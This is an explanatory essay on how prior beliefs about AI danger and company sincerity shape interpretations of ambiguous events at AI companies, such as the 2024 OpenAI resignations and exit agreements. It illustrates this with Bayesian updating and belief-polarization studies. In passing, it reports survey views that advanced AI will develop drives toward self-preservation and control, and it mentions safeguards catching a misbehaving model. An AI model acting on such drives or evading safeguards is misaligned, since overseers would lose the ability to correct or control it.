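# How Prior Views on AI Risk Shape the Interpretation of Ambiguous Events at AI Companies

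## What outsiders can see when an AI company acts

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make decisions that could affect many people, mostly in private. The public learns that a chief executive has left, that a company is holding back a model, or that a safety researcher has quit, but seldom learns why. People explain these events anyway, based partly on what they already believed about AI and the companies.

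In May 2024, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping AI systems smarter than people under human control. Neither said at first what, if anything, had gone wrong. In coverage collected in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper noted speculation that the company had pushed them out, that this was late fallout from the board's brief removal of chief executive Sam Altman six months earlier, or that they were protesting a hidden and dangerous project. Any of these would have led to the same two resignations.

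A governance event is an action by or within an AI company that bears on who controls the company or how it handles risk, such as a dismissal, a resignation, a withheld release or a changed safety policy. An event is ambiguous when the public evidence fits two or more explanations about equally well. Sutskever and Leike presumably knew why they had left, so their departures were ambiguous only to outsiders, and such ambiguity can end when someone who knows the reasons speaks publicly.

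A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence. Two priors matter most here. The prior on danger is the probability that advanced AI will cause catastrophe, and the prior on sincerity is the probability that a company, or a critic of it, means what it says. Few people put a number on either, but most have a rough estimate that shows in how they read the news.

### Who selects the evidence

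Outsiders get most of their evidence about a governance event from official statements, system cards, resignations, leaks and court filings. In each case, someone decides what to pass on, and that person usually has a stake in the matter.

Management controls the wording and timing of the official statement. It also controls the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe tests of its abilities and risks. The developer's own staff choose most of the tests and write up the results, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them on an unreleased model. Researchers still rely on these documents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a risk report and three system cards that Anthropic published between February and April 2026.

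People who resign decide whether to speak and how much to disclose, within the limits of any contract. Within days of resigning, Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat" to products. Outsiders also rely on others to count the departures. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left OpenAI's safety research, but the judgment that departures had decimated its ranks came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who had himself quit after losing trust in the company's leaders. A list of names doesn't show why those eight people left, and researchers who are content and stay don't appear in the news.

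Sources choose which documents to leak, and journalists choose what to print from them. In court, the litigants and their lawyers choose what to present. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company, claiming it had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of bad-faith tactics to slow it down. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former OpenAI employees then filed a friend-of-the-court brief. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his knowledge of company practices. One reason to give this declaration weight is that false statements in court declarations carry legal penalties. But Markov by then worked at Anthropic, a direct competitor, and readers who distrust OpenAI's critics will focus on that first.

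Selection also compounds when a report compiles material that was already selected. "The OpenAI Files", a report by two nonprofit watchdog groups, draws on legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts to question OpenAI's commitment to safety (Nolan, 2025). Such a compilation is useful, but its items may not be independent. Markov appears both among the departures of 2024 and in the court file of 2025, and a reader who sees the two in separate places can easily count one witness twice.

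### What an ex-employee's silence is worth

Piper's reporting in May 2024 gave outsiders less reason to assume that some of the many people who had left OpenAI would have spoken up if it were doing something alarming. Departing employees had to sign an agreement that barred them from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars, as Futurism relayed from the same reporting. Kokotajlo refused, believing this would cost about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

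Some invented numbers show how this weakens silence as evidence. Suppose that nine in ten contented leavers stay silent because they have no complaints, but only three in ten alarmed leavers do. Silence is then three times as common among the contented, so it is fair evidence that little is wrong. Now suppose that leavers could lose a fortune by speaking out, and that eight in ten of the alarmed therefore stay silent too. Silence is then about equally common in both groups, and an outsider learns almost nothing from it. Because signatories could not mention the agreement, outsiders also had no way to know that they should discount the silence.

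People also read the company's response in different ways. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Gizmodo soon reported that leaked papers showed Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the equity threat. The signatures are consistent with Altman lying afterwards about what he knew, but also with a busy executive signing corporate paperwork unread. Which seems likelier depends heavily on the reader's prior on sincerity.

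OpenAI then partly retreated. It promised former staff in a message that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it had released "a majority" of them from those clauses. The company's statement, which Quartz printed, made an exception where the promise not to disparage was mutual. Anyone still under such a clause might be unable to complain about it, so outsiders can't easily tell who became free to speak.

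Silence from employees, though, does not always conceal a serious problem. In June 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers, with Kokotajlo among the organizers, accused the company of recklessness. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the press account of their charges, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The group said in its open letter that employees had signed agreements forbidding them to say more, which may well explain the lack of detail. But such agreements would limit what employees could say whether the undisclosed facts were serious or minor. They make the lack of detail less reassuring, but they are not evidence for the charges.

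### The explanations that recur

Observers of AI companies tend to use the same six explanations for quite different events: real danger, dishonesty, a struggle for power, commercial interest, publicity and ideology. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. By mid-September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several chief executives were also calling for a slowdown, and China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. An outsider could interpret these calls and the 2024 departures in the following ways, none of which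 is an established fact.

| Explanation | Safety researchers leave OpenAI, 2024 | AI executives call for a slowdown, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | They saw work that frightened them | They expect AI to outrun human control |
| Dishonesty | The company broke its word on safety | They have no intention of slowing down |
| Struggle for power | They lost an internal fight | They want to hold back Chinese rivals |
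| Commercial interest | They had better prospects elsewhere | New rules would weigh most on small competitors |
| Publicity | A principled exit raises a researcher's standing | Talk of dangerous AI advertises powerful AI |
| Ideology | They belonged to a movement that expects disaster | They took their fears from that same movement |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. An executive can believe that the danger is real and also notice that a slowdown would suit the firm. Five of the six explanations concern people's motives, which don't settle whether AI is dangerous. A warning issued for publicity may still be true. Ideology is the hardest to separate from real danger, because a researcher who already expected catastrophe when joining a company will sincerely describe what happens there as dangerous. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know what the researcher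 saw, and outsiders rarely learn that through the five channels.

### Who holds which priors

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, puts it near zero. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated such differences by surveying 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe.) Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with various technical concepts.

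The answers formed two clusters. Respondents who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". Respondents with the opposing view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", tended to think that advanced systems will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and that researchers should take catastrophe seriously. When a researcher resigns, someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software has little reason to suppose that the researcher saw something terrible, and will look to office politics or money first. Someone who expects systems to resist control will more readily suspect that the researcher left because of something dangerous.

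The clusters are patterns of correlation, however, and many respondents did not fit neatly into either. In the survey, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77 percent in the paper's main text), yet 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, so the 78 percent figure does not measure how many respondents had a high prior on danger.

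Field also found that many experts barely knew the arguments for worrying about AI. Instrumental convergence is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. According to the paper's abstract, 21 percent of respondents had heard of it. The detailed results show slightly more familiarity, with 21 percent knowing the idea well or fairly well and 63 percent having never heard of it or only heard of it. Less familiar respondents worried less, and Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not having met the arguments, which implies that reading them would change minds. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing the concept and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more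 reason to read about it. Field also gave respondents short passages to read, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article, but their opinions did not shift by a statistically significant amount.

The sample limits these findings. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics. Only 9 percent, at most ten people, worked on AI safety, and most of them came through the fellowship program that funded the study. People with strong feelings about AI risk, in either direction, may have been more likely to answer.

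Other groups give very different figures. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience of a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Before the talk, the median listener put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at around 50 percent, ten times the 5 percent median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. That gap overstates the disagreement, because the audience had chosen to attend and, unlike the researchers, was asked to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. After the talk, the audience's median rose to around 70 percent. The priors also varied in firmness. Of the 15 listeners who knew only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did.

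Risk estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Such an outcome meant, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Estimates also vary with where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics doubted explosive growth more than the researchers at frontier companies did. So when a company's staff warn of runaway progress, an academic asked by a journalist for comment may well start from a lower estimate of its likelihood than they do.

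Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of US adults released on September 30, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Because the same people answered both questions, at least 47 percent (73 plus 74 minus 100) held both views. Concern is less precise than a probability, though, and distrust of executives is only a proxy for the prior on sincerity.

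That combination is consistent, even though the companies are among those warning of the danger, because whether AI is dangerous and whether the companies are sincere are separate questions. A person who fears AI and distrusts the companies can see an executive's call for a slowdown as a bid for advantage. Someone who trusts the executives but thinks AI is a controllable tool will see the same call as an honest mistake. A person can also have little fear of AI and little trust in the companies. One of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing risk was not AI destroying humanity but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". The prior on sincerity applies to critics too, so a person may believe a departing researcher's account of a company while rejecting the forecast of disaster that comes with it.

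## How the same event can move two reasonable observers apart

Two people can read the same news about an AI company, follow the standard rule for revising probabilities, and still move in opposite directions if they disagree about whether the company means what it says. Their growing disagreement therefore doesn't show that either of them is reasoning badly.

The rule is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 80 percent is the same as odds of 4 to 1, and 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. For a claim H and new evidence E:

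odds of H after E = [P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)] × odds of H before E

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose two observers agree that a leaked test report is three times as probable if a company's new model is dangerous as it is if the model is harmless (a likelihood ratio of 3). An observer who starts at 80 percent that the model is dangerous moves to 92 percent (odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1), and one who starts at 10 percent moves to 25 percent (1 to 9 becomes 3 to 9). Both now think danger is more likely, though they still disagree. Four more independent reports of the same strength would take them to 99.9 and 96 percent. Observers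 with different priors on danger move in opposite directions only if they assign the evidence different likelihood ratios.

### A company withholds a model

Likelihood ratios often differ because the evidence is usually someone's claim. The physicist E. T. Jaynes made this point in a 2003 textbook passage, which the blog post *Converging and diverging views* (2009) reproduces. Jaynes wrote that we learn from the evening news that a reporter claimed an event happened in a certain way, not that it did happen that way. How much we learn from the claim depends on how far we trust the reporter.

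Suppose a company announces that it is withholding a new model because the model is too dangerous to release. Two observers both start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the model is too dangerous. One is 90 percent sure that the company is sincere, while the other puts the chance of sincerity at 10 percent and thinks the company probably wants publicity. They agree on the probability that each kind of company would make the announcement, shown in the table. These numbers, like the priors, are invented.

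| | Model is too dangerous | Model is not too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere company | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Publicity-seeking company | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In the bottom row, a publicity-seeking company with a harmless and perhaps disappointing model has a lot to gain from rumors that the model is powerful. If the model really were dangerous, the same company might prefer to sell it quietly before regulators took an interest.

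For the trusting observer, the probability of hearing the announcement if the model is dangerous is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57. If it isn't, the probability is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.085. The likelihood ratio is about 6.7, so the observer's probability that the model is dangerous rises from 50 percent to about 87 percent.

For the distrustful observer, the same calculation gives 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.33 and 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.365. The ratio is about 0.9, which lowers this observer's estimate from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

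The two observers began in complete agreement about the danger and are now 40 points apart, almost entirely because the trusting observer's estimate jumped. The distrustful observer treated what they heard as close to noise, and has not become convinced that the model is safe.

The announcement provides little evidence about whether the company is sincere. If the probability of danger is 50 percent, a sincere company makes the announcement with probability 0.325 and a publicity-seeking one with probability 0.35. The trusting observer's confidence in the company therefore falls only from 90 to 89 percent, and the distrustful observer's from 10 to 9 percent. They still disagree about the company's sincerity almost as much as before, so the next announcement will probably divide them again.

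The distrustful observer's fall below 50 percent depends heavily on the particular numbers chosen. Jaynes wrote that a claim backfires when the hearer thinks deception more likely than the claim itself. A reader of the blog post objected, correctly, that even a deceitful opponent's claim should lower belief only if the opponent would be more likely to make it when it is false. If the publicity seeker would make the announcement with probability 0.4 whether or not the model is dangerous, the distrustful observer rises slightly, to between 53 and 54 percent. Even with the original table, anyone who gives the company more than about a 15 percent chance of being sincere will move up. Observers move in opposite directions only if one of them deeply distrusts the company and also believes that a publicity seeker is more likely to make the announcement when the model is not dangerous. Ordinary disagreement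 about sincerity is enough to make them move by very different amounts. An observer who is evenly split on sincerity would rise to 67 percent, 20 points short of the trusting one.

There is some evidence of this pattern outside invented examples. In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) told representative samples of Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus that humans are warming the climate. Most groups became more inclined to accept the claim, but Americans who strongly supported unregulated free markets became less so. In the Bayesian model they fitted to the answers, this reversal came from active distrust of climate scientists among a small number of US conservatives. The model could produce the reversal because someone who distrusts scientists may expect them to declare a consensus even if the claim is false. That expectation corresponds to the 0.4 in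 the table.

### When opposite movement is consistent with Bayes' rule

Psychologists call it belief polarization when people with opposing views see the same evidence and each become more confident in their own view. Many have treated this as plainly irrational. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when it is irrational and when it need not be. The paper considers observers who agree about which factors matter and how those factors produce the evidence, but differ in their starting beliefs. Such observers can move in opposite directions only if some background factor can affect the evidence other than through the hypothesis.

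Observers can move apart after an announcement if they disagree about the company's sincerity, because sincerity affects whether a company makes the announcement, however dangerous the model is. Disagreement about the model's size might not have this effect. Suppose larger models are more likely to be dangerous, and only dangerous models tend to fail a certain safety test. Observers who disagree about the model's size will start with different estimates of how dangerous it is, but they will still agree that a failed test is evidence of danger.

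Jern and colleagues illustrate the point with an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two spectators agree that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is. Both reason correctly from what they believe, though one of them is wrong about who is playing white. Asking Smith would settle the matter, but it is harder to settle whether a company is sincere by asking it.

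Two observers who initially agree about the main claim can still move apart if they disagree about the source's reliability. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, by Henderson and Gebharter, showed that Bayesian observers can polarize because they start with different views of their sources, even when their views of the hypothesis don't affect how they weigh the evidence. The withheld model is a simple case, because each observer's likelihood ratio depends on their prior on sincerity but not on their prior on danger.

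In practice, the two priors may not be separate, because a broad outlook on a technology can shape both how dangerous a person thinks it is and how they interpret an event. Jern and colleagues reconsidered a 1991 experiment in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical descriptions of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Both groups became more certain of their original views on whether nuclear power is safe. Supporters may have thought that breakdowns are inevitable and that a good plant contains them, while opponents may have thought that a safe plant has no breakdowns. These assumptions could explain the result without the bias to which it was usually attributed. An AI company's report that its safeguards had caught a misbehaving model could divide readers in the same way.

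Jern and colleagues stress that this is only a possible account of the nuclear study, because the original experimenter did not record what participants assumed. Almost any reaction looks rational if one can invent the assumptions behind it. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which they supplied the assumptions. They recruited 417 people online to diagnose a patient with one of four made-up diseases, which belonged to two classes. A chart of past cases gave everyone the same starting point, and participants then saw two conflicting test results. Bayes' rule implied that they should become more confident in their first diagnosis, become less confident or stay as they were, depending on which diseases the tests pointed to.

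Participants were more likely to become more confident when Bayes' rule called for it. Among those first asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 percent became more confident when they should have, compared with 22 percent when their confidence should not have changed. Without that prompt, the most common response was to become *less* confident, even when Bayes' rule called for more confidence. In every condition, many participants responded wrongly. So people's revisions tend in the direction the theory predicts, even on a topic in which nobody has a stake, but we cannot assume that any given pair of observers who disagree are good Bayesians.

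### How a main belief escapes the blame

A belief about sincerity is an auxiliary belief, meaning a second belief that affects how evidence bears on the first. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) shows how auxiliary beliefs can protect a main belief from evidence that seems to refute it. In the classic example, from astronomy, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Two astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Observers found that planet, Neptune, a year later. One of the astronomers, Urbain Le Verrier, then proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein later explained the oddity with general relativity.

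Bayes' rule divides the blame between a main belief h and an auxiliary belief a. If an event d rules out their both being true, and fits every other combination equally well, then:

P(h after d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a if h)] / [1 − P(a if h) × P(h)]

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements had roughly this form. An executive denies having known about a clause, and then documents containing it turn up with the executive's signature. An observer can no longer believe both that the executive is honest and that the executive reads such documents before signing them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one observer was 90 percent sure of the executive's honesty and, independently, 50 percent sure that the executive reads such documents. This observer's confidence in the executive's honesty falls from 90 to 82 percent, and the belief about reading falls from 50 to 9 percent. For an observer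 who began at 50 percent on both beliefs, each falls to 33 percent.

If the first observer had been 90 percent sure that the executive reads everything, confidence in the executive's honesty would have fallen from 90 percent to 47. A main belief is protected only when the observer can give up a less certain belief instead, so it matters whether any independent evidence supports the excuse. Astronomers could look for Neptune, and in principle an investigator could find out how the executive handled other paperwork. An observer who never checks, and produces a new excuse for each new document, may be relying on something that doesn't exist, as Le Verrier did with Vulcan.

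Gershman does not claim that people reason this way. Motivated reasoning, in which people process evidence to reach the conclusion they want, could explain many of the same observations. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to measure people's beliefs before they see the evidence and then check whether their revisions follow from those beliefs. When Gershman wrote, nobody had done this systematically for auxiliary beliefs.

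### Fraud beliefs during the 2020 vote count

Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager (2023), in *A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election*, came closer. They surveyed 1,642 Americans. The survey took place on November 4, when six key states were still counting votes, according to the Dartmouth news article *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems*. Respondents said whether they wanted Joe Biden or Donald Trump to win and how strongly, how likely their candidate was to win the true vote, and how likely fraud was to affect the outcome. Each respondent then saw a randomly assigned map of a hypothetical final result, either a Biden win or a Trump win, and answered questions about fraud again.

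Belief in fraud rose among people whose candidate lost on the map and fell among those whose candidate won. Both changes were larger in people with stronger preferences, whether Democrats or Republicans. About a third of the sample attributed a hypothetical loss almost entirely to fraud. This looks like a clear case of people believing what suits them.

The researchers then built a Bayesian model from beliefs about how common fraud was, who would win the true vote and which side fraud would help. The model did not include which candidate anyone wanted to win, but it still reproduced the partisan pattern. It also fitted the answers better than models of motivated updating or models that left out some of these beliefs.

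A small calculation shows how that is possible. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other side will steal the election, and a 90 percent chance that their own candidate will win if it doesn't. Decisive fraud would make a loss certain. If the candidate loses, the voter's belief in fraud should rise from 20 percent to 71 percent. For a voter with the same suspicion who expected even chances in a fair race, it should rise only to 33 percent. If the candidate wins, both should drop the idea that the other side stole the election. The calculation doesn't depend on what the voters want. Their preferences predict their conclusions about fraud because people who strongly prefer a candidate also tend to expect that candidate to win, and to think that any cheating is done by the other side.

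*Suspicious Minds* reports separate survey data on the same election that fit this account. Voters on the losing side who had not expected to lose lowered their ratings of the vote count's accuracy after election day, compared with those who had expected to lose. Biden voters who had not predicted his victory also lowered their ratings, by about half as much. These voters got the result they wanted, so disappointment can't explain their loss of trust, but surprise might.

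Supporters' wishes may still have shaped their prior beliefs, by making them too confident of victory and too ready to suspect the other side. In a 2022 conference abstract, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues called the process "rational inference from biased prior beliefs", which leaves open where the bias came from. The respondents were also reacting to imaginary results. And *The Heart Trumps the Head*, on the 2016 election, found that people gave more weight to information they welcomed whether or not it agreed with their prior beliefs, which priors alone would not predict.

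The study gives observers of AI companies a reason to be slower to accuse others of bad faith. If people who fear AI take a withheld model as proof of danger, and people who despise the company take it as marketing, the split alone doesn't show whether either group is reasoning well or fooling itself. To make the argument that Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues made about voters, a researcher would need to know what each observer believed about danger and sincerity *before* the announcement, and commentators rarely put those beliefs on record. Events at AI companies also have more possible explanations than "they won" and "they cheated", so a flexible enough model could fit almost any reaction after the fact.

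The study also suggests that directly debunking a false belief may fail unless the debunking also addresses the other beliefs that support it. In the withheld-model example, further warnings from the company would do little to persuade the distrustful observer. An outside test that both observers trusted would do more. If its result were three times as probable for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, it would raise the trusting observer's estimate from 87 to 95 percent and the distrustful observer's from 47 to 73 percent, cutting the gap between them nearly in half.

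### Is a sound update from a bad prior reasonable?

Bayes' rule governs only how people update their old beliefs, so someone can apply it perfectly and still reach an absurd conclusion. Slate Star Codex's blog post *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* gives the example of a friend in Berkeley who reports seeing an animal walk past the house. If the friend says it was a coyote, the author believes it, because coyotes live in the hills nearby. If the friend says it was a polar bear, the author assumes a mistake, a lie or a hallucination. This is sensible, though people call the same behavior bias when their opponents do it. On this view, someone who dismisses all evidence for vaccine safety is attempting normal reasoning but failing at it, because they have a very strong prior on something false and give new evidence too little weight.

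The post is right that observers can diverge without any special defect in their thinking, but a reasonable observer should have a good basis for their prior beliefs as well as correct arithmetic. Confidence that there are no polar bears in Berkeley rests on much more experience than the belief that the other party would steal the 2020 election, which was false. *New research shows 2020 U.S. vote counts were extraordinarily accurate* (Dolan, 2025) reported on an analysis of audits in 856 jurisdictions, where the average error was a few thousandths of a percent and did not systematically favor either candidate. Respondents on November 4 could not have known about those audits, and a reasonable belief can turn out wrong, but they could have asked what their suspicion was based on. Following the news was no substitute for asking that. In *Examining false beliefs about voter fraud*, a survey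 that began three days after the media declared Biden the winner, most Trump voters believed that fraud was widespread, particularly those who knew more about politics and followed the election more closely.

The same question applies to the two observers of the withheld model. A 10 percent prior that the company is sincere is reasonable if it comes from a record of broken promises, but much less so if it comes from a general dislike of technology firms. A 90 percent prior is similarly weak if it rests only on liking the founders. Observers can partly check a prior about sincerity, because companies leave a record of what they said and then did. A prior about danger is harder to check, because there is no record of past catastrophes from advanced AI to count. Real withheld releases also come with details that can support or undercut what the company says, and a prior doesn't excuse ignoring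 them.

An observer can apply one test without settling which prior is right. If an event would lower one's belief in a claim, its absence has to raise that belief, at least a little. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who fails this test by growing more convinced that a roulette wheel favors red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. They call this "inevitable belief reinforcement", and no set of priors can justify it. Had the company in the example made no announcement, the trusting observer's belief in the danger should have fallen from 50 percent to 32 percent, and the distrustful observer's should have risen to 51 percent. A critic who would have called the company equally dishonest whether it warned about its model or stayed silent may have good grounds for that opinion, but can't count the company's choice as evidence for it.

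## How ambiguous events come to be remembered as proof

The two observers of the withheld model drew different conclusions from a single announcement, and neither had to make a mistake to do so. A series of unclear events can push people much further apart, often through an error that is easy to make and hard to notice. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) illustrates this error with a teacher marking an exam. When a student gives an unclear answer, the teacher can reasonably use an existing opinion of the student to help interpret it. A student with a good reputation may therefore get a higher mark than a student with a bad one for the same unclear answer. The error is to then treat the two marks as further evidence that the first student is better, when they differ only because the teacher already thought so.

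Double updating means using a prior to interpret an unclear signal, then counting that interpretation as new support for the prior. Someone who trusts an AI company may reasonably guess that an unexplained resignation was an ordinary career move. But if they later recall it as "another harmless departure" and a reason to trust the company, they are treating their existing trust as new evidence.

### Remembering the interpretation and forgetting the event

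*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models this process. The world is in one of two states, A or B. For an AI company, A might mean that it is careful about safety and B that it is careless. Over time, an observer receives signals about which state is the true one. Signal a points to A, signal b points to B, and an ambiguous signal, ab, could be read as either. Clear signals point to the true state more than half the time, while ambiguous signals are equally common in both states.

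The observer reads an ambiguous signal as a if A currently seems more likely, and as b if B does. The observer then stores only that letter and forgets that the signal was unclear. The observer applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to the stored letters.

In the paper's example, clear signals are right two times in three, so each signal stored as a doubles the odds of A and each one stored as b halves them. Half of all signals are ambiguous. One observer starts 75 percent confident of A and the other 25 percent. Both then see the same ten signals, not counting two dates on which nothing happens.

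| Signal | First observer stores | Confidence in A | Second observer stores | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 75% | | 25% |
| a | a | 86% | a | 40% |
| ab | a | 92% | b | 25% |
| ab | a | 96% | b | 14% |
| b | b | 92% | b | 8% |
| a | a | 96% | a | 14% |
| ab | a | 98% | b | 8% |
| a | a | 99% | a | 14% |
| ab | a | 99.5% | b | 8% |
| ab | a | 99.7% | b | 4% |
| b | b | 99.5% | b | 2% |

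The clear signals, three a's and two b's, slightly favored A. Observers who ignored the five ambiguous signals would have ended with double their starting odds on A, the first moving from 75 to 86 percent and the second from 25 to 40 percent. Instead, the second observer became almost certain of B.

Ignoring the ambiguous signals is correct because they are equally common in both states and so have a likelihood ratio of 1. Guessing at their meaning doesn't help. The first observer starts with 75 percent confidence in A, so the chance that an ambiguous signal was originally an a is about 58 percent. If it was an a, confidence should rise to 86 percent, and if it was a b, confidence should fall to 60 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, those two results average exactly 75 percent. An observer who remembers that the signal was unclear therefore stays at 75 percent, but one who stores it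 as "a" treats a 58 percent guess as certain and moves to 86 percent.

The order of events also matters, though it wouldn't for someone who remembered everything. Suppose the first observer sees the same ten signals with the two b's first, then the five ambiguous ones, then the three a's. The two b's lower the observer's confidence in A to 43 percent, so the observer reads all five ambiguous signals as b and ends with 16 percent confidence in A instead of 99.5 percent. Similarly, a scandal in an AI company's first year could affect how people interpret every ambiguous event that follows.

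More evidence does not necessarily fix this. If clear signals are right two times in three, a person can permanently settle on the wrong state once more than a quarter of all signals are ambiguous. When half are ambiguous, as in the example, someone who wrongly favors A has a two in three chance of remembering the next signal as support for A.

People might store evidence this way because they often have to act on it at once. Fryer and colleagues show that interpreting unclear signals according to one's current belief is close to the best policy for someone who cares mainly about making the right decision now. A more patient person would do better to interpret unclear signals at random for a while, and to follow their belief only once it was based on enough clear signals. The model implies that people who must keep taking a position on unclear signals, which would include commentators who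 explain each resignation on the day it happens, will polarize faster than people who rarely have to. The researchers left this prediction for others to test.

### Do people do this?

Fryer and colleagues ran an online experiment with 608 participants. On a scale from −8 to 8, each person rated the claims that human activity is causing temperatures to rise and that the death penalty deters murder. For each topic, they read six short summaries of real research, some favorable to the claim, some unfavorable and some unclear. After each summary, they rated which way its evidence pointed, without being able to look back at the text. After the six summaries, they rated the claim again.

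People's prior beliefs affected what they thought they had read. Going from one end of the range of priors to the other shifted the interpretation of a summary by 0.8 standard deviations, or a little over one point on the scale for the unclear climate summary. As the researchers say, this effect alone is consistent with Bayes' rule.

The evidence for double updating must come from the final beliefs. The summaries were close to neutral on average, so people who counted them once should have moved toward the middle. Yet 55 percent of participants moved further from the average final belief on at least one topic. Only 33 percent did so on each topic taken separately, so the 55 percent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. When the researchers instead measured distance from the scale's neutral point, the share for at least one topic fell to 46 percent. Some people also give slightly different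 answers when they rate the same claim twice, which could account for part of the movement. Beliefs about climate change became significantly more spread out overall, but beliefs about the death penalty did not.

One result doesn't fit the model, which predicts that people will distort both the summaries that agree with them and the ones that disagree. Participants exaggerated the summaries that agreed with them, but there was no clear sign that they distorted the others. The researchers warn that the sample may have been too small to establish this pattern.

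Fryer and colleagues also concede that their experiment cannot rule out Bayesian reasoning. As in the nuclear power study, nobody measured the background beliefs that might have made the participants' reactions consistent with Bayes' rule. They prefer their own account because it is more direct, and they call that judgment subjective.

In *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) later tested the same model on a question closer to judging a company, whether to trust a financial adviser. They showed about 2,000 people videos of two advisers who disagreed on four topics. Each adviser was right twice and wrong twice, and two of the topics were hard enough that many viewers couldn't tell who was right. The researchers estimated that 63 percent of participants treated unclear advice as good when it came from the adviser they already preferred. A model that allowed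 for this bias also predicted the choices of people left out of the estimation better than a purely rational model did. However, the 63 percent depends on their model being roughly right, because the researchers had to infer from a few choices both which topics a person found unclear and how that person was learning.

Rabin and Schrag describe an older experiment by Darley and Gross that avoids one weakness of these studies, which is that people who arrive with different opinions may also differ in how they interpret evidence generally. Darley and Gross created the difference in opinion themselves, by showing one group of students a nine-year-old girl in a well-off neighborhood and the other group the same girl in a poor one. Among students who saw only this, the two groups' estimates of her reading level differed by 0.4 of a school grade. The gap was almost a full grade among students who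 also watched a video, identical for both groups, of her answering questions with mixed success.

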